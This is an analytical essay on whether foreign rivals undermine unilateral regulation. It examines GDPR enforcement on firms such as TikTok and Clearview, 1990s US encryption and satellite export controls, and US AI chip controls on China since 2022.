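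The approval for the United States covers only companies that join a dedicated scheme. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier schemes, in 2015 and 2020, after Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, complained that American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data. Before the Commission approved the third scheme in 2023, President Biden ordered limits on the agencies' surveillance and created a body to review Europeans' complaints. The United States, the largest rival, changed its surveillance rules, at least on paper, to keep data flowing from Europe.

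### What opponents predicted

In March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that it would put European companies at a disadvantage in AI against competitors in North America and Asia. That November, the centre's parent organisation, ITIF, wrote in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that it "was widely predicted" that the GDPR would make European technology companies less competitive globally.

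Fewer people said outright that foreign companies would ignore the law. The legal scholar Dan Svantesson came close when he warned that Europe was claiming authority over foreigners it had no means of punishing. He called this "bark jurisdiction", as opposed to "bite jurisdiction". But he was criticizing how far the law claimed to reach, not arguing that there should be no law.

The Clinton administration had responded to the 1995 Directive by promoting industry self-regulation, so there was good reason to doubt that the United States would copy Europe. But American companies in the 1990s mostly feared that Europe would cut off their data. They were assuming that Europe would enforce its rules, so the Directive is a poor test of the non-compliance claim, and the rest of this section concentrates on the GDPR.

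### Did other countries follow?

Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts every country that has passed such a law since Sweden did in 1973. The total reached 172 in March 2025, up from 120 at the start of 2017. An average of 5.4 countries a year have passed their first privacy law since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* gives a lower total, but by either count most countries now have a privacy law.

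Some of these countries have barely enforced their laws, and many passed them before the GDPR existed. But many of the newer laws openly follow the European model. Albania's parliament, for example, declared its 2024 law aligned with the GDPR. CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps such laws, thinks governments copy Europe partly because they share its concerns and partly to keep data flowing.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect in 2012. Bradford argues that companies will follow strict EU rules worldwide if the European market is too large to abandon, the EU can enforce the rules, and running a separate version for other countries would cost more than it saves. Companies also can't escape the rules by moving their headquarters, because the rules protect consumers, who stay where they are. Companies that have paid to meet the European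 standard may then lobby their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

Companies can fairly easily treat data differently by country, which weakens the first half of this argument. In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to customers everywhere, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to American ones shortly before the law took effect. The Los Angeles Times blocked European readers.

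Other critics accept that privacy laws have spread but doubt that the EU deserves the credit. Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran, in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2021), compared American state bills with the GDPR and California's 2018 privacy law, and concluded that the states were mostly following California. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, but 24 states had passed their own by July 2026, with 20 of these in effect, according to *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*. Who inspired these laws matters little for testing the prediction, because opponents expected rivals to stay unregulated and many of them have since passed privacy laws.

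### China's version

China's Personal Information Protection Law resembles the GDPR closely enough that a European lawyer would recognise most of it.

| | GDPR | China's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In effect since | May 2018 | November 2021 |
| Foreign companies covered | Those that serve people in the EU or monitor them | Those that serve people in China or analyse their behaviour |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
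| Ways to send data abroad | Mainly approved countries and standard contracts | Government security review, standard contract or certification |
| Regulator | Independent authorities | Cyberspace Administration, which answers to the Communist Party |

The two laws differ most in how they treat the state. China's law applies to government bodies, but they can use people's data without telling them if another law requires secrecy or if telling them would interfere with official duties. When a government body breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from its superiors to correct the violation. The GDPR has gaps too, since it doesn't cover national security and the police have separate rules. But Europeans can take their governments to independent courts, and Schrems showed that one person with a good case can get an agreement with the United States struck down.

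China's law therefore does little to protect anyone from the Chinese government, but it does limit Chinese companies, the rivals that opponents of the GDPR had in mind. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the taxi-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, under this law and two others. The fine wasn't purely about privacy, because Didi had annoyed officials by listing its shares in New York against their wishes. In 2024 the government eased the law's limits on sending data abroad, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*.

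Europe wanted privacy for its own residents, and it could have that even if no other country passed a similar law, as long as the companies holding Europeans' data obeyed European law.

### Did foreign companies obey?

The most visible evidence is the fines, including €1.2 billion for Meta and €746 million for Amazon (The Irish Times, *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog*, 2025). Ireland handles most of the large cases because the companies involved have their European headquarters there. By September 2026, its regulator had imposed fines of about €4.5 billion but collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5% (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

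An unpaid fine doesn't necessarily show defiance, because an Irish court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything, and companies with good lawyers can delay this for years. LinkedIn is still contesting a €310 million fine from October 2024 (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) covers the latest round), and Google went to court in November 2026 over a €403 million fine for its handling of location data. Some delays end in payment. In September 2026 TikTok dropped its appeal against a British fine from 2023 and agreed to pay £12.7 million, as reported in The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). Companies that appeal at least accept the courts' authority, but a penalty that arrives years late is a weak deterrent, and the company keeps whatever it earned in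 the meantime.

TikTok's other case is more relevant because it concerns China directly. TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, kept European users' data in the United States and Singapore but let staff in China read it remotely. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined it €530 million. The regulator found that TikTok hadn't shown that the data was safe from Chinese laws on counter-espionage, terrorism and intelligence, although its own assessment had identified how far those laws depart from European standards. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had also said that it stored no European data in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some.

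The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok appealed, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the courts let the transfers continue in the meantime because stopping them would do the company damage that was nearly impossible to calculate. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the order to stop. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, it did so because the regulator had refused to consider one expert's opinion on Chinese law and hadn't explained why TikTok's new security measures didn't justify a milder order. The regulator has to decide again, and TikTok can keep sending data to China until it does (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*).

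Clearview AI is the best example of a company that ignored the rules. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview maintains that European law doesn't apply to it, and it has no European branch whose bank account regulators could seize.

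Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview has challenged the fine in court. Its lawyers told the Court of Appeal in October 2026 that matching faces isn't monitoring behaviour, and that an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that having foreign police forces as customers doesn't put a company outside the law (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). A ruling against Clearview would settle whether the law covers such companies, but would leave open how to collect fines from them.

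The GDPR works best against companies that have business to lose in Europe. TikTok has advertisers and millions of users there, and it has at least changed some of its conduct. In 2022 it rewrote its privacy policy to name China among the countries where staff could see users' data, and the Irish regulator accepted the new version. Clearview wants images of Europeans' faces, but it has less to lose because it doesn't need European customers.

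Fines are also weak evidence about the thousands of companies that no regulator has investigated. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They recorded which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, each site contacted when somebody opened a page. Websites cut these contacts substantially, including sites that the law didn't cover. This is the opposite of what one would expect if foreign firms had ignored the law, though it doesn't show that they complied fully.

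### What the GDPR cost

Investors reacted quickly. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European and American technology companies before and after May 2018. Relative to the American companies, the European ones had about 18% fewer deals, and their average deal was about 40% smaller. Together, these figures imply that European ventures raised roughly half of what would have been expected from the American comparison (0.82 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49). ITIF reported that investment had "fallen by more than 50 percent", which isn't quite right, because the study measured a gap with the United States, not a simple fall.

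The 2018 paper had only a few months of data. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), also compared Europe with the rest of the world and still found fewer deals and less money invested. The losses were largest for new companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers, as one would expect if the GDPR was the cause. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone. This could deprive companies of more than money, because a lead investor usually vets and advises them too.

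A comparison with America overstates Europe's loss when investors move their money from one to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and nine of Europe's move to America. Europe now has 91 and America 109, so Europe appears to be down about 17% relative to America, although it lost only 9% of its deals. Someone worried about rivals may reasonably care about the whole gap, but it doesn't measure how many European deals disappeared. The study also can't show whether the effect lasted. European venture investment reached a record in 2021, but so did American investment, so the record doesn't show whether the effect had ended.

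In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They reasoned that nobody knows in advance which apps will become popular, so halving the number of new ones also eliminates some future hits.

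Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group. An app that left the store in 2018 may have done so because of the GDPR, because Google removed it for breaking the store's rules, or because its developer had lost interest. These causes are hard to tell apart without a set of similar apps that the GDPR didn't affect, and the researchers thought the study probably overestimated the number of exits caused by the GDPR. Their objection seems right, especially for copycat and abandoned apps, but it is weaker as an explanation for the fall in new apps.

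Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the suppliers of web technology used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15% fewer suppliers. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but advertising suppliers remained more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues likewise found that Google lost less business than its competitors.

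None of these studies puts a value on the privacy that people gained. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, notes that the apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law. When an app that made its money by selling users' locations closes, the model counts the closure as a loss to consumers, even if they would not have used the app had they known about the sales.

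The studies of apps and web suppliers also don't compare European companies with foreign ones, so they don't test the opponents' claim that Europe would lose to rivals who escaped the rules. An American developer with European users faces the same rules as a German one, so a fall in the number of apps could hurt both equally. Google did gain on its smaller competitors, but that was because it could afford to comply or because websites trusted it to. A smaller European advertising company could reasonably object that it lost business to Google whatever the reason.

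### Europe's plan to loosen the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and others would have made it easier to use such data to train AI. Germany supported amending the law, while Austria, Estonia and Slovenia saw no need to, according to Stieffatre's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

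The member governments agreed their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition but accepted easier rules for AI training, including some use of sensitive data with safeguards. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who announced the agreement, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The European Parliament had not yet agreed a position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes.

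European governments therefore now accept part of the argument about competitiveness, though that doesn't prove it was correct. Schrems called the Commission's proposal to loosen the rules "a gift to U.S. Big Tech", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the proposal didn't go far enough. If American companies could ignore the GDPR while their European competitors obeyed it, they would have little reason to lobby for a weaker version.

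### The two verdicts

The GDPR is less than ten years old, so each half of the claim gets only one mark.

The prediction that rivals would not comply was partly right. Opponents of the European rules were wrong about other countries, since most, including China, now have privacy laws, as do nearly half of the American states. They were more accurate about companies. Clearview has defied several regulators, and TikTok is still sending data to China more than a year after the Irish regulator told it to comply or stop. Most large foreign companies have neither left Europe nor ignored the law, although they have been very successful at postponing fines.

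The GDPR probably reduced investment in young European companies, at least in its first year, and it may have prevented some useful apps. Whether Europe would have been better off without it depends on how much its residents value their privacy, which nobody has measured in a way that allows comparison with those losses. The evidence that rivals' non-compliance caused the losses is much weaker. Most of them came from rules that applied to everyone selling to Europeans, and would have occurred even if every foreign company had obeyed.

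## Encryption and satellites: export controls on goods that others could sell

European privacy law has power over foreign companies because they want European customers. Export controls restrict sales to customers abroad, who may be able to buy the same product from another seller. In disputes over export controls, the claim that rivals won't comply therefore means that foreign companies will supply a product if American companies can't.

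This objection is more serious for exports than it was for CFCs, where a cut did some good even if other countries carried on. An export control is meant to keep a product away from certain buyers. If those buyers can get an equally good one elsewhere, the control achieves nothing (100% leakage, in the terms of the earlier pollution example), and the companies that obeyed it lose the sale.

### The test of foreign availability

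The American legal term for this problem is foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a controlled product from suppliers the controls don't cover. The Export Administration Act, reproduced by Justia, barred the president from restricting goods that foreigners could supply freely and in sufficient quantity and quality to make the restriction ineffective. The president could make an exception for national security.

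The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* turns this into a test with four conditions. The country must actually be able to get the product, from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in sufficient quantity. For a hostile country, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs, so one foreign company advertising the product wouldn't count. If the product meets all four conditions, the commerce secretary lifts the control unless the president overrides the finding. A president who does so must then negotiate with the other suppliers' governments to cut off that supply.

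This test wasn't required for encryption or satellites in the disputes described here. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list, but exempted it from mandatory reviews of foreign availability. In 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce list to the munitions list, which the test doesn't cover.

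### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find the right one on ordinary office computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far too many to search this way.

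Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. But until late 1996 the government treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The government then let companies export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to build in "key recovery". Under that system, an agent would hold a spare key and give it to authorised officials on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

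The security agencies wanted to keep reading the messages of terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce warned that the spread of encryption would make it harder to get "information vital to national security".

Software companies answered that strong encryption was spreading abroad anyway. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting foreign encryption products in April 1993, and its president presented the results to Congress that year and the next. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe called the controls "futile, because strong encryption products are readily available overseas". In 1998 an official advisory committee reported that many business customers refused to buy software without strong encryption.

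### Counting the foreign products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a survey from George Washington University. They started from the company's database, which had listed 656 foreign products in December 1997. In three weeks they found 149 more, mostly by searching the web, but also by posting requests on internet mailing lists and looking through trade magazines and buyers' guides.

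| Outside the United States, May 1999 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Encryption products | 805 |
| Countries making them | 35 |
| Products known to use strong encryption | At least 167 |
| Companies making or distributing products | 512 |

Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. A product counted as "strong" if it used one of five methods that allow keys much longer than 56 bits. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average, based on products that their partner laboratory had obtained over the years.

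Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby against the controls, paid for part of the work. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the count doesn't measure sales, and some of the products added since 1997 may have been older ones that the earlier survey missed. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that some foreign products might be weaker than their labels indicated, and that customers couldn't tell.

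Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is better evidence of lost business. German banks could get only 40-bit versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, so Brokat sold them software that raised the encryption to 128 bits. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies in Ireland sold a similar product. Customers kept using American browsers but bought the stronger encryption from these foreign companies.

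Some American companies, including Sun and RSA, bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship from countries with looser rules. Key recovery hurt sales too, because foreign competitors told customers that every American product had a back door for the US government. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised "full strength cryptographic security with long keys and no backdoors".

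### The relaxation of 2000 and what the delay gained

The government largely gave up on key recovery in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a single technical review, except in countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* criticized the convoluted definitions and reporting duties, but the government had removed the main restriction.

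The agencies had a better case than the survey suggests. They gained as long as most people used weak encryption by default, even if some determined criminals found strong products. A few American companies wrote the software that most of the world used. The 1996 study suggested that the controls may have discouraged those companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Even after the relaxation, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

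Foreign products were not always a safe alternative either. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of governments that had chosen the machines partly for Switzerland's neutrality.

So the controls probably gave the agencies several more years of easily readable messages, though nobody outside the agencies can say what those messages were worth. The weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the export-grade keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them, which left users exposed, including Americans.

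### Satellites become munitions again

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite, crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, joined a review of the failure and gave their findings to the Chinese without a licence. The Pentagon concluded that the engineers had probably led China to the true cause of the crash. This alarmed Congress because a country that improves its space rockets may also improve its missiles.

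The Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, but Congress ordered them back onto the munitions list from March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). American companies then needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or with the London insurers who covered most launches. Milbank's *ITAR reform a work in progress* explains that a foreign satellite containing even one ITAR-controlled part also came under ITAR, so the US government could stop a French company from launching it in China.

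The French company Alcatel responded by designing a satellite without such parts, which it began to market as "ITAR-free" in 2002. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules and ordered more than six from European and Israeli suppliers. Customers in friendly countries left too, including Telesat Canada, which was tired of the paperwork. China also developed its own communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

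Parts suppliers had similar trouble. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian manufacturer, said his company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because the licensing delays were "unacceptable". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 257 organisations reported that export controls had encouraged foreigners to avoid American products or design them out, and one described itself as "the supplier of last choice".

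### How much of the lost market share was due to the rule?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured the American share of the satellite market in several ways. The table shows two of them. The second covers only commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the equator.

| Period | US share of satellite manufacturing revenue | US share of geostationary communications satellites launched |
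| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the transfer | 63% (1996–98) | 72% (1994–98) |
| 1999–2001 | 52% | 66% |
| 2002–06 | 42% | 62% |

The share of revenue fell twice as much as the share of these satellites. The revenue figures include satellites for governments and the low-orbit fleets that Iridium and Globalstar launched in the late 1990s. Both companies went bankrupt in the telecoms slump, and Teledesic cancelled plans for an even larger fleet. American manufacturers had supplied most of the low-orbit satellites, so they would have lost a lot of business under any export rules.

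The timing also weakens the case against ITAR. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two to three years after the order, so most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 had been ordered before the transfer. Yet about half of the fall in revenue share came in those years.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) adds that many satellites launched in 1996–98 were ordered under ITAR, so those years are a poor baseline for the market without it. The American share was nearly back to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. American government orders, which foreign companies could hardly compete for, may explain part of that recovery, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that ITAR was driving the American industry out of the market.

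Surveys of companies estimate the damage more directly, though companies that dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate its cost. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR in 2003–06, about 17% of the industry's actual foreign sales but little more than 1% of its total sales. The State Department had rejected fewer than 1% of licence applications, and companies complained mainly about delay. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed a loss of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward* cautions that European manufacturers had also caught up on price and technology.

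### The reversal

In 2012 the Departments of Defense and State sent Congress their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Satellite Industry Applauds DOD's Sec. 1248 Report on Satellite Export Controls*, the departments concluded that communications satellites without classified components weren't critical to national security and contained no technology unique to the United States, which was in effect a finding of foreign availability. SpaceNews reported that they also concluded that rules stricter than those of other satellite-exporting countries were weakening the American space industry.

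In January 2013, Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list, and the new rules came out in May 2014 (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). The embargo on China stayed, and because China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, the reform did little to win back the customers who had wanted them most.

By then the ITAR-free satellite had nearly disappeared. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped the line by 2013. It blamed the State Department for trying, in SpaceNews's words, to bring "every satellite nut and bolt" under ITAR. American investigators had also found that the company's best-selling ITAR-free model contained controlled American parts, which suppliers such as Aeroflex in New York had provided without the right licences.

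### Why other sellers could fill the gap

Encryption was extremely hard to control because researchers had published the best methods, a competent programmer anywhere could use them, and copying the finished software cost almost nothing. When the American government held a competition for a new encryption standard, 10 of the 15 entries came from abroad, and a Belgian design won in 2000.

Governments didn't agree on a common limit that would have held suppliers back. All the major producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent, but their rules differed. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, set a 64-bit limit for mass-market products, but each member still decided for itself what to license. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (Shehadeh, 1999) called the regime ineffective.

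Satellites were much harder to copy than encryption. A large one cost $200–500 million, and five companies dominated the market, three of them American. But the two European companies already had factories and engineers, so they only needed to replace the American parts, and European governments didn't treat commercial satellites as weapons. Two capable suppliers were enough to weaken the control once their governments declined to join it. These suppliers still depended on some American parts, which gave the US government some leverage. Such leverage also matters for controls on AI chips, which have few suppliers.

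### The verdicts on encryption and satellites

For encryption, the prediction was right. Foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies couldn't export, and foreign governments mostly allowed it. The case gets one mark because the United States dropped the main restriction in 2000. The inference that the controls were therefore a mistake is unsettled. American companies lost some valuable business and users everywhere got weaker security, but the agencies probably gained years of access to messages, and the value of those messages is still secret.

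For satellites, the prediction was right ten years after the transfer. European governments had not adopted the American rule, and in 2009 a Chinese rocket launched Palapa-D, an ITAR-free satellite that Thales had built for an Indonesian operator. The prediction can't be scored for today because the United States has reversed the transfer. The clearest complaints date from after 1999, when companies were already losing orders, so they were only partly forecasts.

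The inference was right for satellites too, although the industry overstated its losses. The rule held back China's launch business for a while, since the first ITAR-free satellite didn't fly on a Chinese rocket until 2005. But the United States could have kept its satellites off Chinese rockets without treating a sale to Canada as an arms sale, and since 2014 it has done so.

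## Advanced chips for China since 2022

European satellite makers got around the American rules by replacing a few American parts. Nobody has managed that for the most advanced AI chips, so the controls the United States placed on them in October 2022 started with a better chance of working. Critics still expected them to fail. Some thought allied countries would sell China whatever American companies couldn't. Others thought China would get American chips anyway or learn to make its own.

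### What the controls cover

The US rules of 7 October 2022 require a licence to send China any chip that exceeds set limits on how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Both speeds matter because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. The rules also cover the machines for making advanced chips, and Americans need a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. Foreign companies' chips can fall under the rules if they are made with American technology, which almost every maker of advanced chips uses.

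Very few companies can do each step of making advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines for this, as Chhabra told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony for the American AI company Anthropic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that the processors need. Controlling these chips therefore requires only a few governments to cooperate, whereas any competent programmer could write encryption software.

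The rules have changed often since 2022.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First US controls on AI chips and the machines that make them |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands add their own controls on machines |
| October 2023 | US tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China |
| December 2024 | US adds fast memory, more machines and more Chinese companies |
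| April 2025 | US blocks the H20, another slowed-down Nvidia chip |
| May 2025 | US withdraws the AI Diffusion rule, a plan to license chip sales worldwide |
| August 2025 | US allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says China may buy the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | US starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent receive H200s under Chinese import licences |
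| November 2026 | US extends the rules to chips that Chinese companies use remotely |

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips under the looser policy, and the US government approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military.

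Few of those chips arrived, mainly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The following month Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but they had to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

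By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's delay is surprising given the prediction that China would take every chip it could get. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. It then announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

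### Dutch and Japanese suppliers

When American officials announced the controls, they admitted that the measures would lose their effect if other countries didn't join. The Netherlands had not let ASML ship EUV machines to China since 2019, at the urging of the first Trump administration. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to go further. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, and a year later it added two older models.

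The prediction that allied suppliers would fill the gap was wrong about the most important products. No allied company sold China EUV machines or a replacement for Nvidia's best chips. The American government had more leverage than it had over satellites, because ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the EUV machines. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, describes both countries as unwilling participants. They still objected to parts of the American approach, including limits on what their own people may do for Chinese chipmakers.

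The prediction was more accurate for older machines. Almost a year passed between the American and Dutch rules, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could. In 2024 China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales, mostly of equipment that the rules didn't cover. A factory can make fairly advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, though this costs more and produces more faulty chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made processors for Huawei this way since 2023.

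### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Nvidia has argued against the controls for years, and until recently it also denied that anyone was smuggling its best chips into China. But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

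*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had obeyed the export rules. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said he learned of a government investigation into it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is also investigating.

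Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because it was against his company's interest, but it doesn't show how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The wide range suggests that people outside the trade know little about the scale of the smuggling.

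Prosecutions give, at best, a minimum estimate of violations. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A much larger case is still pending. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, reports that prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

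Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in data centres abroad, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their best models this way in South-East Asia.

The November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, because the chips might be sent on to China. The government is unlikely to have imposed this requirement on friendly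 countries if it thought the problem was small.

Still, smuggling and renting didn't replace what the controls took away. According to Anthropic, one executive at a Chinese cloud company said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Executives who want Washington to let them buy chips have a reason to say this, but they would have less to complain about if they could easily get all the chips they needed.

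### China's own chips

In May 2023 Huang told the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, it would build its own. It has done so, but in small numbers. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

Anthropic has published two comparisons of Chinese and American output that are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American companies produced about 100 times as many. Multiplying these figures gives a gap of about 400 to 1 in total computing power. The company's paper of May 2026 cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a gap of 25 to 1.

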